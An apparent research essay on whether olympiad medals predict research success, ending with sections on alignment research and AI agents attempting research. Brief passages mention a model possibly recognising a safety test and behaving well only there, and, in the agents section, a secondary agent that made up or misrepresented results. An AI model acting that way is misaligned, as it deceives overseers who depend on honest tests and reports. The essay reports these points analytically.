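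In their article, Güllich and colleagues answered two related objections, range restriction and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones). They replied that neither could explain a negative correlation. This answers those objections well, but it doesn't address selection that depends on early performance, which can reverse a correlation. The article's main text doesn't discuss this possibility, and Güllich and colleagues don't seem to have published a separate reply.

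Kell and Wai argue in *Right-Tail Range Restriction* that range restriction has often hidden links between experts' traits and their skill, and that these links can reappear when a sample includes enough people from the far end of the range.

A study that avoids the problem would follow everyone who competed at 14, including those who later gave up. Researchers have done something close to this with IMO contestants and with the children in the precocious-youth study, and in both groups the higher scorers did better.

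### Is it better to start broad?

On average, world-class athletes had played two other sports over about nine years of childhood and adolescence. They had practised other sports more than national-class athletes had, by 0.51 standard deviations. Güllich, Macnamara and Hambrick (2021) had already argued in *What Makes a Champion?*, using data on sport, that early breadth predicts world-class performance and early specialisation doesn't. The 2025 review adds gaps of 0.58 for scientists and 0.39 for opera composers.

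The researchers offer three possible explanations. Trying several disciplines makes people more likely to find the one that suits them best. Learning in different ways may also make them better learners and give them more ideas to carry from one field to another. And people who don't specialize too early may be less likely to get injured, burn out or get stuck with something they no longer enjoy. These explanations are plausible for science as well as sport, but the review tests none of them directly.

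The breadth found among scientists may not have come early. One of the two science comparisons covers professions and hobbies outside science, and the other adds study and work in other scientific disciplines. A laureate who took up painting at 45 could count as broad. Biographers also write more about Nobel laureates than about other eminent scientists, so more of the laureates' hobbies may be on record. The evidence on composers, from 911 operas by 59 people, concerns variety within an adult career. Composers did better with an opera when they had previously written more music of all kinds, and worse when they had previously written more operas of the same genre.

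Selection could also produce some of the link in sport. A reader of The Common Reader suggested that late starters need more talent than early starters to reach the same level. If so, the late starters in elite samples would be unusually gifted, and their other sports might have contributed nothing.

Güllich and Barth, in *Effects of Early Talent Promotion on Junior and Senior Performance*, found that athletes who joined talent programmes young did better as juniors and worse as seniors. The programmes may have harmed the athletes, for instance by making them specialise too soon, or they may have picked early developers whom others would have overtaken anyway. Güllich and Barth discuss both possibilities.

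In Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best in the world*, Brooke Macnamara, who co-wrote the review, says its findings overturn the popular idea that 10,000 hours of practice produce mastery. Edson Filho, a sports psychologist not involved in the review, notes in the same article that gymnasts peak much younger than other athletes and that the analysis leaves out money and coaching. Money and coaching could both affect the result, since children who try three sports usually have parents who can pay for them.

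### Should programmes stop choosing early stars?

Güllich and colleagues think that early stars and later top performers are mostly different people. They write that "early top performance is not a sensible selection criterion" for programmes that want to produce the best adult performers. They recommend looking for young people who are above average but not at the top, and who have practised a good deal in their main discipline and in others.

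Their own figures don't support this advice. If a programme picked junior internationals, about 18% of them would become senior internationals, compared with about 0.4% if it picked at random from the other athletes. To do better than the first programme, the second would need a way of choosing athletes that raised its success rate more than 41-fold.

Breadth is unlikely to be that signal. If breadth follows bell curves of equal width in two groups, and their averages differ by half a standard deviation, someone two standard deviations above average has about 2.7 times an average person's odds of belonging to the higher group. The gap comes from comparing world-class adults with national-class adults, so it may not apply to teenagers in general, but it gives an idea of how far breadth falls short.

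The advice would make more sense if early stars often reached the international level but hardly ever the very top. The review reports that junior and senior medallists are also nearly 90% different people. But medals are scarcer than championship places, so here too early stars could still be many times more likely than others to succeed later. In mathematics, their relative advantage is largest for the rarest achievements.

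The review's argument about incentives is better. If programmes admit only the top performers at 14, parents and coaches have a reason to make children specialise years earlier. This could happen even if early performance predicts success very well, and it would be harmful if breadth helps in the long run. Güllich and colleagues suggest that teachers encourage gifted physics students to take a second programme in computer science, ecology or philosophy. A programme could follow that advice and still admit the students with the best results.

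## Whom do olympiads miss, and does early support help?

Olympiads reach few girls, few teenagers in poor countries and few able students outside a small number of schools. Early support can offset some of this. In randomised experiments, teaching has raised contest scores and summer programmes have led more teenagers to science degrees. No experiment has yet followed participants long enough to measure their research output.

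### Girls

In 2025, 69 of the 630 IMO contestants were girls, or 11%, according to the IMO's *Results*. In 2024, 81 of 609 were girls, or 13%, the highest share on record. The share was about 5% in 1990 and 8% in 2000, but both figures are rough because the IMO's *Timeline* gives no gender for many contestants from those years. At the first contest, in 1959, six of the 52 contestants were girls, about the same share as in 2025.

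The informatics olympiad has had even fewer girls. *An Update on the Female Presence at the IOI* (2015) found that in every year from 1998 to 2006, girls made up 2% or less of the contestants whose gender the study could determine.

Girls have had their own contest, the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO), since 2012. It began with 19 countries, according to EGMO 2026's *Opening ceremony*, and had grown to 67 teams and 260 contestants by 2026. Many girls evidently want to compete, but their share of IMO contestants has risen by only about two percentage points since EGMO began.

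The best evidence on why so few girls reach the olympiads comes from the American Mathematics Competitions, the open contests where selection for the US team starts. In *The Gender Gap in Secondary School Mathematics at High Achievement Levels*, Ellison and Swanson (2010) found that the gap between boys and girls widens sharply towards the top scores. The highest-scoring boys came from many kinds of school, while nearly all the highest-scoring girls came from a very small set of elite ones. This suggests that a shortage of able girls isn't the whole explanation, because the top girls would then be spread across schools much as the top boys are. Ellison and Swanson conclude that almost all the girls who are capable of these scores don't achieve them.

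The contests may also discourage girls. In *Dynamics of the Gender Gap in High Math Achievement* (2018), the same researchers looked at students who narrowly missed qualifying for the next round. Some stopped entering, girls more often than boys. Narrowly missing a medal at the IMO does not seem to affect later careers, but IMO contestants have already come through several rounds of selection without giving up.

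### Countries and schools

High-income countries had about 15% of the world's population but 48% of the IMO contestants from 1981 to 2000 and 64% of the gold medallists, according to Agarwal and Gaule. A person in a high-income country was therefore about ten times as likely to win gold as a person elsewhere. Some of the gap comes from the limit of six contestants per country, which holds back India and China. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but had won three gold medals by early 2025, compared with Romania's 86, as Agarwal and Gaule wrote for the IMF. The limit can't explain Africa's record, because dozens of African countries could each send six contestants.

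In the same article, they credit better talent-spotting and training for India's rise from 52nd place in 2017 to fourth in 2024. India's supply of able teenagers can't have changed that much in seven years. Ethiopia, with more than 100 million people, has yet to send a team. IMO (2026) listed it among four countries that would attend the Shanghai contest only as observers.

Schools within one country can differ almost as much. In *Do Schools Matter for High Math Achievement?*, Ellison and Swanson (2016) compared American schools with similar students and found large differences in how many top scorers they produced. A few schools produced far more year after year than their intake would suggest. Further checks suggested that differences between students were not the main reason. Many teenagers at ordinary schools could presumably have scored as well with the same teaching.

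Programmes that look for overlooked talent through the olympiads have the same problem. The 2026 trial of online training recruited mostly in developing countries, but Agarwal and Gaule report that 76% of the participants had a parent with a university degree, 57% had travelled abroad for something other than a competition, and nearly all had internet access at home. Contests also favour students who start early, because later starters have years of training to catch up on.

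Maryam Mirzakhani, the first woman to win the Fields Medal, would have been hard to identify as talented at 12. At her school in Tehran she did badly on a maths test, reportedly tore up the paper and said she would never study the subject again. Iran was then setting up training camps and university workshops for gifted students, and within a few years she had won two IMO gold medals, though her story doesn't prove that the camps led to her success.

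### The families of Nobel laureates

Top scientists also come from a narrow group of families, even where no contest selects them. *Access to Opportunity in the Sciences* (Novosad, Asher and colleagues, 2024) used fathers' occupations to estimate where Nobel laureates' families ranked in income and education within their own countries. The average science laureate came from around the 90th percentile, and about half came from the top 5%. If family background made no difference, the average would be the 50th percentile.

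This doesn't show how much talent is wasted, since able parents tend to have both better jobs and able children, but it does affect how we should read the olympiad studies. A contest that mostly finds children from comfortable families will look accurate if researchers judge it by prizes that mostly go to people from comfortable families. Some of the people it misses never had the chance to win a prize, so researchers don't count them as misses.

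### Equal scores, unequal careers

Agarwal and Gaule report that IMO contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34% fewer mathematics papers and receive 56% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same score.

These percentages come from reading the regression coefficients, −0.337 for papers and −0.560 for citations, as percentage changes. The regression used the logarithm of one plus the count, so converting the coefficients directly gives exp(−0.337) − 1, or 29% fewer papers, and exp(−0.560) − 1, or 43% fewer citations.

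The converted figures are also approximate because they describe "papers plus one". On this scale, high-income contestants average 0.531, equivalent to 0.7 papers. Subtracting 0.337 leaves about 0.2 papers, a drop of 70%. There is little doubt that a gap exists, because the coefficients are about eight times their standard errors, but no single percentage describes its size correctly.

About 26% of contestants from high-income countries took a PhD in mathematics. At equal scores, the rate was 15 percentage points lower for contestants from low-income countries, 10 percentage points lower for those from lower-middle-income countries and 4 percentage points lower for those from upper-middle-income countries. In the same regression, each additional IMO point was associated with a rate 1.1 percentage points higher. The gap between low-income and high-income countries is therefore as large as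 the difference associated with about 14 IMO points. For papers and citations, the gap is equivalent to about 12 IMO points. For comparison, 13 points separated the lowest bronze from the lowest gold at the 2026 contest.

Agarwal and Gaule offer several explanations and can't choose between them. Students in poorer countries may enter contests mainly to get into a good university, and lose interest in mathematics once they have. They may also train harder for the IMO, in which case the same score would indicate less ability. Contestants from low-income countries scored about three points higher on average than those from high-income ones, which is consistent with harder training. But rich countries presumably have better training camps, and many of the poorest countries send no team, so the poor countries that take part are unusual. Surroundings may also matter, since weak universities teach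 less and make academic careers less attractive, and people short of money take jobs that pay sooner.

The loss of these mathematicians would also matter less if they had become good biologists or engineers. Medallists from low-income countries were 11 percentage points less likely than others to work in university mathematics, but no more likely to work elsewhere in universities, and not clearly more likely to have a visible job in industry. By subtraction, they were about 8 points more likely to have no online profile. Some of them may be doing valuable work that doesn't show up in a web search.

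Agarwal and Gaule roughly calculate that the whole group would have published about 10% more papers and received 17% more citations if contestants from all the poorer countries had published as much as contestants from high-income countries with the same scores. The gain is modest partly because only 11% of contestants came from low-income countries. The loss from teenagers who never enter a contest could be much larger, but contest records can't measure it.

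### Medallists who emigrate

If surroundings explain the gap, medallists who move to a better environment should do better. Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021), in *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, tested this on about 2,200 medallists from 1981–2000, allowing for each person's score, home country and year of competition. Medallists who moved to the United States had about 5.2 times as much citation-weighted output in mathematics as those who stayed in their home country, and those who moved elsewhere had about three times as much. The chance of giving an invited talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians was 0.8% for those who stayed and about 5 percentage points higher for those who moved to the United States.

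In the 2021 results, migrants to the United States were six times as productive as people who stayed at home, but had less than twice the citation-weighted output of other emigrants. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that migrants to the United States are up to six times more productive than migrants to other countries. *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), the published version, repeats that claim.

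Even the comparison with medallists who stayed at home is shaky, because Agarwal and colleagues couldn't trace 45% of the medallists and counted all the untraced ones as having stayed. If a quarter of the medallists emigrated, 75 of every 100 would count as having stayed, including the 45 untraced. Most of those 45 presumably published no mathematics. If none of them did, the other 30 would have 2.5 times the average output of the 75, and the migrants' lead over them would fall from 5.2 times to about two. That correction is probably too large, because some of the untraced medallists did stay at home and leave mathematics.

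In the published version, Agarwal and colleagues report that most of the difference arises because academics in the United States produce more than academics at home, and less of it because medallists abroad are more likely to enter academia. Academics are easy to find online, so missing profiles should have less effect on the comparison of their output.

Selection is harder to rule out. The medallists who most want to do research are also the most likely to apply to American graduate schools and get in. Adjusting for IMO scores removes little of this selection effect, since scores explain only about 8% of the variation in who takes a maths PhD.

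Kahn and MacGarvie (2016) made a better comparison in *How Important is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, which studied foreign students who earned American doctorates, some on Fulbright fellowships that required them to leave the country afterwards. Among students from poorer countries, those who had to leave went on to do less influential research than those who didn't, but there was little difference among students from rich countries. This suggests that a researcher's surroundings matter, and that avoiding a weak research environment helps more than anything particular to the United States.

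Many contestants would like to move abroad but can't afford to. Agarwal and colleagues surveyed 610 former contestants, most of them recent. Of those from developing countries, 66% wanted to study in the United States as undergraduates, and 25% did. When they explained why they hadn't applied there, 57% called tuition or living costs a very important reason, while only 11% to 15% of all respondents said the same of the immigration climate. The sample may not be typical, since national team leaders distributed the survey and contestants chose whether to answer.

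The 2021 study estimated from these figures that total scientific output would rise by 42% (up to 50% in the published version) if everyone who wanted to study in the United States could. The estimate assumes that moving causes the entire difference between migrants and stayers, and that newcomers don't displace anyone. However, the economists Borjas and Doran found that an influx of Soviet mathematicians after 1991 displaced some American ones.

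Emigration may also harm the countries that lose their best students. The Center for Global Development's *The BIG Idea* presents the scholarships in Britain that Agarwal and Gaule's organisation runs for medallists. It argues that these countries also benefit, because emigrants send back knowledge and money and the prospect of studying abroad makes younger students work harder. Its main evidence for the second point is that interest in the organisation's own preparatory courses rose when it announced the scholarships. The first group of just over 30 scholars is too small to show much about research, even when they are older.

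### What free training achieved

The 2026 trial tested a cheaper kind of help, teaching students where they live. Its 620 participants had typically ranked in the top 20 of their national contests. Agarwal and Gaule sorted them into groups of four with similar scores on a selection test, then offered the 18-week combinatorics course to two randomly chosen students in each group. The course included a 90-minute live class, homework and individual feedback on written solutions each week, while the control group had only the textbook and a study plan. The trial therefore measures how much teaching adds to studying alone from a good textbook, rather than the full effect of training.

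The gain of 0.16 standard deviations on the final exam has a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.31. In their main analysis, Agarwal and Gaule gave a score of zero to the 40% or so of participants who didn't sit the exam. Absentees were equally common in both groups, which limits the bias from this choice. The effect stayed positive when they gave the absentees other plausible scores, and narrowly lost statistical significance only when they assumed that the absentees would have done better than three-quarters of the control group.

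Agarwal and Gaule's fund ran the programme, so they had an interest in the result. But they registered the main analysis in advance and commissioned an outside mathematician to write the exam.

The average gain is low partly because most students used little of the course, with an average of about one active month. Dividing the effect of the offer by that month of extra work gives a gain of 0.157 standard deviations per month. Assuming the same monthly gain over the full course gives the 0.66 standard deviations that Agarwal and Gaule report.

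The gain of 0.66 is a projection, not an observed result, and it assumes that each month helps as much as the one before. It also assumes that the offer affected students only through their recorded weeks of activity, which reflect homework more than attendance. A student who attended every class but handed in no homework would count as inactive, and anything that student learned would inflate the estimated gain per month.

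Few traits helped predict who would stay active. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the selection test stayed active about a week longer, and girls were active for nearly two weeks less than boys. Age, English, parents' education and years of contest experience made no clear difference.

Agarwal and Gaule suggest giving many students access, seeing who persists and then investing more in those who do. Their experiment didn't test this policy, but it gives a reason to take medals seriously. They note that the IMO may select for persistence as much as for ability. If so, a medal is evidence of persistence that a questionnaire and a short test can't provide. That would help explain why medallists become mathematicians more often than children who did extremely well on the maths SAT.

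The course's estimated effects were larger for students with existing advantages, although the researchers had expected it to help most where good training is scarce. The effect was 0.27 in capital cities and 0.05 elsewhere, 0.20 in countries with strong IMO records and 0.09 in the others, and 0.25 for students above the median on the selection test and 0.01 for those below it. None of these differences is statistically significant at the 5% level, so they don't show that the course favours students who already have advantages. But they also don't support the hope that free online teaching alone will close the gap.

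Being offered the course did not make students more likely to reach the next IMO. Among the 39 who did, those offered the course scored 2.8 points higher (interval 0.3 to 5.3) on the combinatorics problems than the control group, which averaged 6.0. There is no sign that the course made them better at mathematics in general, because the advantage was confined to combinatorics.

All of these results concern contest mathematics. Among IMO contestants from 1981–2000, scoring three more points was associated with about a three-percentage-point higher chance of earning a maths PhD, but three points gained from a combinatorics course may not predict the same increase. The participants were 16 or 17 on average when they joined, and the first joined in 2023, so it will be at least ten years before anyone can compare their research.

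### Meeting inventors

Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked American patents to tax records and found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. They then asked whether growing up around inventors partly explained this gap.

Children who grew up in an area with many inventors in one kind of technology were more likely to patent in that technology. General advantages such as good schools or ambitious parents would not easily produce such a specific match. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if women in their area did so, but male inventors had no such effect on them. The researchers estimate that the gender gap in inventing would halve if girls grew up around as many female inventors as boys do male inventors.

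Families choose where to live, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment. But the researchers found that children who moved to an inventive area when young were more affected than those who moved later, as one would expect if exposure itself mattered. The result suggests that some able teenagers don't become researchers because they have never met one, a problem that more contest training would not fix.

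### Places on a summer programme

*STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) reports an experiment on this kind of contact. An elite technical university offered secondary-school students from underrepresented groups a place on one of three science programmes: a week on campus, six weeks on campus, or six months mostly online. It had more suitable applicants than places, so it chose among them by lottery.

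Students who won a place on the six-week programme were more likely to go to university, to attend a better one and to graduate. The programme raised the share who graduated in a science or engineering subject within four years by about a third. Safety-themed summer camps could use the same design wherever they have more good applicants than places.

The gains in graduation came entirely from students attending better universities. The rise in science degrees was larger than the change of university alone would explain, so the programmes probably also changed what students wanted to study. The participants were already strong students with an interest in science, so this is good evidence that a few weeks can change a young person's direction. But we can't tell from this whether the programmes led to more research, since most science graduates never do any.

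### Special classes and schools

Studies of gifted education usually rely on a regression discontinuity at the entry cutoff. *The Long-Run Impacts of Specialized Programming for High-Achieving Students* (Cohodes, 2020) examines accelerated classes in Boston for children aged about 9 to 12. The classes had no clear effect on test scores, but they increased the share of children who later finished school and went to university, mainly among Black and Latino students.

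Card, Chyn and Giuliano (2024) found a similar pattern in *Can Gifted Education Help Higher-Ability Boys from Disadvantaged Backgrounds?* In one large American school district, being classed as gifted raised disadvantaged boys' chance of entering university by 25 to 30 percentage points, again without a visible effect on test scores. It did little for girls, who were already more likely to go. Programmes like these seem to work more by keeping students on an academic path than by improving their test performance, so exam results after a year would not show most of the benefit.

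A Dutch programme let gifted secondary-school students leave some ordinary lessons to work on their own projects. Booij, Haan and Plug (2016), in *Enriching Students Pays Off*, found that students admitted to the programme got better grades, took more science, and later chose more demanding subjects at university.

The evidence that selective schools help is weaker. *The Elite Illusion* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and Pathak, 2014) compared students who narrowly got into Boston and New York schools that admit by exam with students who narrowly missed. Those who got in did hardly any better on later tests. Such schools have famous alumni largely because they admit very able children.

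These comparisons measure the effect on students who only just qualified, and future leading researchers are more likely to be well above the cutoff. A student far ahead of the class may gain more from acceleration than a borderline student, or may learn the material without a programme. The later success of the grade-skippers in the precocious-youth study is tentative evidence that acceleration helps such students, but the comparison was not randomised.

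## Does contest skill resemble the skill of alignment research?

Contest skill only partly resembles the skill of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Contests and alignment research both reward the ability to work through hard technical problems accurately. But alignment researchers also have to choose their problems, spend months on them and judge unclear results, and contests test very little of this. Contest results could still predict success in alignment research despite these differences, much as scores on a maths exam taken at 12 predict patents decades later.

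### What contests leave out

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) divides mathematical research into six stages: noticing a pattern and proposing a conjecture, proving or disproving it, checking the proof, working out why the result holds, explaining it to others, and applying it elsewhere. Contests mostly test proving and disproving, with a little checking and explaining.

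Even at that stage, research problems differ from contest problems. Contests have a fixed syllabus and a large archive of past problems, so contestants can practise techniques that will probably come up again. In research, Liu notes, a technique that solved one problem often fails on the next. A wrong step early in a long project can waste everything built on it, and it is often hard to tell whether a partial result is worth anything. The published literature is of limited help because it contains errors and omits failed attempts.

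Alignment researchers can also find it harder to agree on what a result shows than mathematicians, who can usually agree in the end on whether a proof is correct. A model that behaves well in a safety test may be safe, or it may have recognised the test, and researchers can disagree for years about which is true.

### What mathematicians say

Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, told contestants at the 2001 IMO that research differed in scale and novelty from the problems they had just faced. He compared the change to moving from a sprint to a marathon. He also said that a researcher doesn't know for sure what to prove, or whether it is true. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”*, a collection of passages posted on the forum LessWrong, includes his speech.

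The same collection quotes Timothy Gowers, who won IMO gold and a Fields Medal, as saying that the students who solve problems at astonishing speed "are not always the most successful research mathematicians". He thinks strategic abilities matter more in the end, such as picking problems likely to be fruitful and knowing when to give up a line of thought. In *How do IMO Problems Compare with Research Problems?*, Gowers (2011) adds that the differences between the two kinds of problem go deeper than the IMO's exclusion of university-level concepts.

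G. H. Hardy, writing about Cambridge's mathematics exam, argued that no exam can really test originality, because the only real test is original work, which nobody can produce in an exam room. He thought that examiners who try anyway end up setting a kind of game, and students learn its tricks.

William Thurston, another Fields medallist, complains in *Mathematical Education* (1990) that contests reward quickness over depth and favour puzzles with a hidden trick, which discourages people who think well but slowly. He compares contests to spelling bees, whose winners don't necessarily write well. He also warns that students who race ahead can end up with gaps in their knowledge that they are too embarrassed to admit. But he accepts that some of the best contestants become good mathematicians. The school leagues he describes give teams about an hour for several problems, so his complaint about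 speed fits them better than it fits the IMO, which allows ninety minutes per problem.

Tanya Khovanova, an IMO gold medallist who now teaches research to younger students, has also lost enthusiasm for contests. In *PRIMES STEP Experience* (2026), she says that problems used to contain more interesting ideas, but now the solution to a good problem is online within an hour, so nobody can reuse the idea. She also thinks that training for speed is losing its value as people leave more calculation to computers, although she made this point about an American contest for middle-school students, not the olympiad.

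Evan Chen accepts that olympiads are very different from research but wishes people would stop repeating it. He writes that he only hears it from people who are belittling medallists. He also values contests for reasons unrelated to research skill. In advice on his website, he says they gave him one of the best peer groups available and most of his friends.

These mathematicians mostly agree that contests and research differ, which is compatible with the link between IMO scores and later research. Gowers compared people who had already reached Cambridge or a research career, so range restriction could make speed look less important than it is.

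A commenter on the LessWrong collection argues that contests are very different from research but still predict it amazingly well compared with anything else available at that age. The commenter guesses that a hundred of the best and youngest gold medallists would probably include a future Fields medallist. Past results support this guess. About 1.8% of the gold medallists from 1981–2000 have won a Fields Medal, so even a hundred chosen at random would include a winner about 85% of the time.

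The collection's author replied that great mathematicians with long experience of supervising students could predict better by talking to teenagers for a few hours. That is possible, but neither person in the exchange offers evidence for it, and few recruiters have such mathematicians to do their interviews.

### Four kinds of alignment research

How much contest skill carries over depends on the kind of alignment research. The comparison below is a judgement based on what each kind involves, not on measurements of how medallists perform.

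Some researchers run experiments on models, such as training a language model on a narrow set of harmful answers and measuring whether it starts to behave badly in general. Informatics contestants are likely to be good at the programming, since they can write correct code quickly and find their own bugs. But at the IOI, contestants learn straight away from the grading system when a program is wrong, while an experiment with a bug or a badly chosen measure often produces a plausible number and no warning. Neither olympiad tests statistics or how to design a fair comparison between two methods.

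Interpretability researchers try to find out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. When the network is small, this can be a lot like solving an olympiad problem. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out that a network trained to add numbers modulo 113 was doing it with sines and cosines. Mathematics contestants spend years practising how to try small cases, spot a pattern and guess the rule behind it. Large language models are much messier, and an explanation can fit every example a researcher tries and still be wrong. Contestants know that a neat answer exists, and expecting one could be a handicap when studying these models.

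Mathematical theory is the closest match. Researchers in this area try to prove, for example, that an agent of a certain type will let people switch it off. They need the IMO's main skill, building an argument with no gaps. They also need university-level mathematics and, above all, good definitions, which contestants never have to choose for themselves. A proof about switching off an agent is useless if the "agent" in the proof behaves nothing like a real system. Liu thinks it is unclear whether ability in one area carries over to another even within mathematics. Combinatorics relies heavily on technique, while some other fields depend on large theories built up over decades.

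Conceptual alignment researchers ask how advanced AI systems might fail and which problems deserve attention, often before anyone can build a system to test. Contest training should help them notice when a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. But they disagree mainly about the premises themselves, which are given in a contest. They also have no grader to tell them when they are wrong, so someone who has learned, as Thurston feared, to hide gaps in their understanding could spend a long time pursuing a mistaken idea.

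### Medallists in the field

Some alignment researchers have olympiad backgrounds. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training language models on human preferences, won a silver medal at the 2008 IMO. John Schulman, one of the OpenAI founders who took part in olympiads, moved to Anthropic in 2024 to focus on alignment.

A list of olympiad participants who succeeded in alignment research can't show whether recruiting medallists works, however long it is, because it leaves out everyone who failed and everyone who never competed. A list of 20 successful medallists would look the same whether 40 medallists had tried alignment research (a hit rate of 50%) or 400 had (a hit rate of 5%). The list also doesn't include the base rate. If half of similar applicants without medals also succeeded, a hit rate of 50% would be a lift of 1, meaning that having a medal didn't help predict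 who would succeed.

A complete list of successful alignment researchers would give coverage but not the hit rate. Deedy Das's count of medallists by employer doesn't give the hit rate either, because it includes people who work on products, computing infrastructure or making models more capable. It could also reflect employers' preference for medallists. The data needed would cover everyone who applied to a research programme in a given year, including those it rejected, with their contest results and a later assessment of their work by people who didn't know those results.

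### AI systems at the olympiad

AI systems can now solve olympiad problems as well as the best contestants. Google's systems reached silver-medal level on the 2024 IMO problems. In 2025, according to Liu, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. In July 2026, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each claimed a perfect score, which only seven human contestants achieved.

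Xiaohongshu says that it received the problems after the human contestants had finished, that nobody helped the model during the test, and that it sent the solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. In his own informal test, Das gave the same problems to four other models and reported full marks for all of them.

The models have since moved well beyond contests. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, that he had worked on with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations specialising in computer-checked proofs certified it the next day. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes Alpöge's account,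 in which he steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics.

AI can do some research mathematics as well as contest problems. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* points out that many of the famous results refute a conjecture with a single counterexample, but also quotes Gowers as saying the models can find proofs of difficult statements. Mathematical theory, the kind of alignment research closest to the olympiads, is therefore also the kind in which AI systems can already do much of the problem solving.

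### Agents that did the engineering but not the research

Machine-learning research has been harder to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One was an alignment question about how language models take on different personas and how far developers can control them. It came from a team that included researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The other question was about detecting when the data a model receives has changed.

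The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional money for computing. They did all the engineering. They also reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The human researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

Reviewers gave both papers low scores on a scale of 1 to 6, with a 2 for the personas paper and a 1 for the other. The engineering was already done, so their reviews help show what else experienced researchers look for. David Africa of the AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personas paper, found the choice of experiments bizarre and thought the personality traits looked hand-picked, the data were too limited, and one of the measures might be circular. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals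 without success and then concluded that no signal could work.

The agents' initial ideas were good and resembled the authors' early approaches. But the personas agent settled on a method after five of the 42 hours it had set aside for exploration. The other agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had about 110 hours left. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. Africa wrote that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

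Contests train some of the skills the agents lacked. IMO contestants practice abandoning failing approaches and budgeting their time, but only over the four and a half hours they get for each set of three problems. They get almost no practice in choosing data or deciding whether a finding is interesting enough to publish.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the study has serious limits. It covers only two papers. The reviewers had already answered the papers' questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected the study's design.

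The models tested are also no longer the strongest. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that almost all tests of research agents used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It cites a test of scientific work on which Opus 4.8 scored 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Fable 5.1 53% and Astra 65%. The developers reported the last two scores themselves, but the increase is large enough that repeating the experiment with newer models might give a different result.

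Agents also struggled with open-ended research on a larger benchmark. *Into the Unknown* (2026), by Kim and colleagues, has agents write a follow-up to each of 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. An AI judge decides whether each follow-up is honest about its data and methods, complete, and good enough for an expert in the field. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), nine agents wrote 135 papers, of which only 21 passed the first check and none passed all three. The standard is strict, since a paper that fails one criterion fails the whole check. The result also depends partly on the judge. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced GPT-6 Astra as the judge, it gave inconsistent answers about a fifth of the time on whether a paper passed the first two checks.

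### Is a medal worth less now?

If a machine can solve olympiad problems, the skill itself is worth less. Research groups need fewer people to write routine code or fill in the details of a proof if agents can do it. Some of that skill will go into checking the agents instead, since somebody has to notice when they are wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a secondary agent made up or misrepresented results, but the main agent caught all five before the final draft, so the checking may also become automated.

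The usual reply is that a medal was always a proxy for general ability, and nobody recruited medallists for their answers to olympiad problems. A 17-year-old who gets a perfect score is no less able because an AI system gets one too.

The agents' failures show that a machine can be much better at solving problems than at research judgement when developers have trained it intensively on tasks with checkable answers. That doesn't refute this reply, because people develop differently, and someone who is good at one demanding kind of thinking tends to be good at others. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, but even if that is true of Claude, it doesn't follow that it is true of a teenager.

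But the reply assumes that research will keep demanding the same mix of abilities. Suppose that a researcher's success is the average of two equally variable abilities, problem solving and judgement, and that the correlation between them is *ρ*. Suppose also that a contest measures problem solving perfectly and is related to judgement only through it. The correlation between contest results and research success is then

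√((1 + *ρ*) / 2).

If AI takes over all the problem solving, only judgement matters, and the correlation falls to *ρ*.

| Correlation between problem solving and judgement | Contest and success when both abilities matter | Contest and success when only judgement matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The figures are invented, and real contests measure ability less well than this, but the example shows that the disagreement depends on how closely problem solving and judgement are related. A medal remains a good signal if the two usually go together, but loses most of its value if they are only loosely related. The mathematicians who stress strategy over speed suggest a loose relation, but they were mostly describing people who were already exceptional.

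The studies of IMO contestants can't answer this question, because they measured success when mathematicians did their own problem solving. They also don't show how much of the link between contest performance and later success came from problem solving alone.

If medallists' problem-solving ability had a quarter of the usual spread, range restriction would reduce even the optimistic correlation of 0.7 to about 0.24 among them. A recruiter choosing between two gold medallists would therefore learn more from something each had investigated without being told what to look for.

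AI could also weaken the signal by helping contestants cheat. The IMO and the IOI supervise their exams, so their medals should remain trustworthy. Early rounds done at home, such as the first round of the German Physics Olympiad, are much more vulnerable to cheating, because a model that can solve olympiad problems could do much of the contestant's work. Recruiters should therefore give less weight to unsupervised rounds than to supervised finals.

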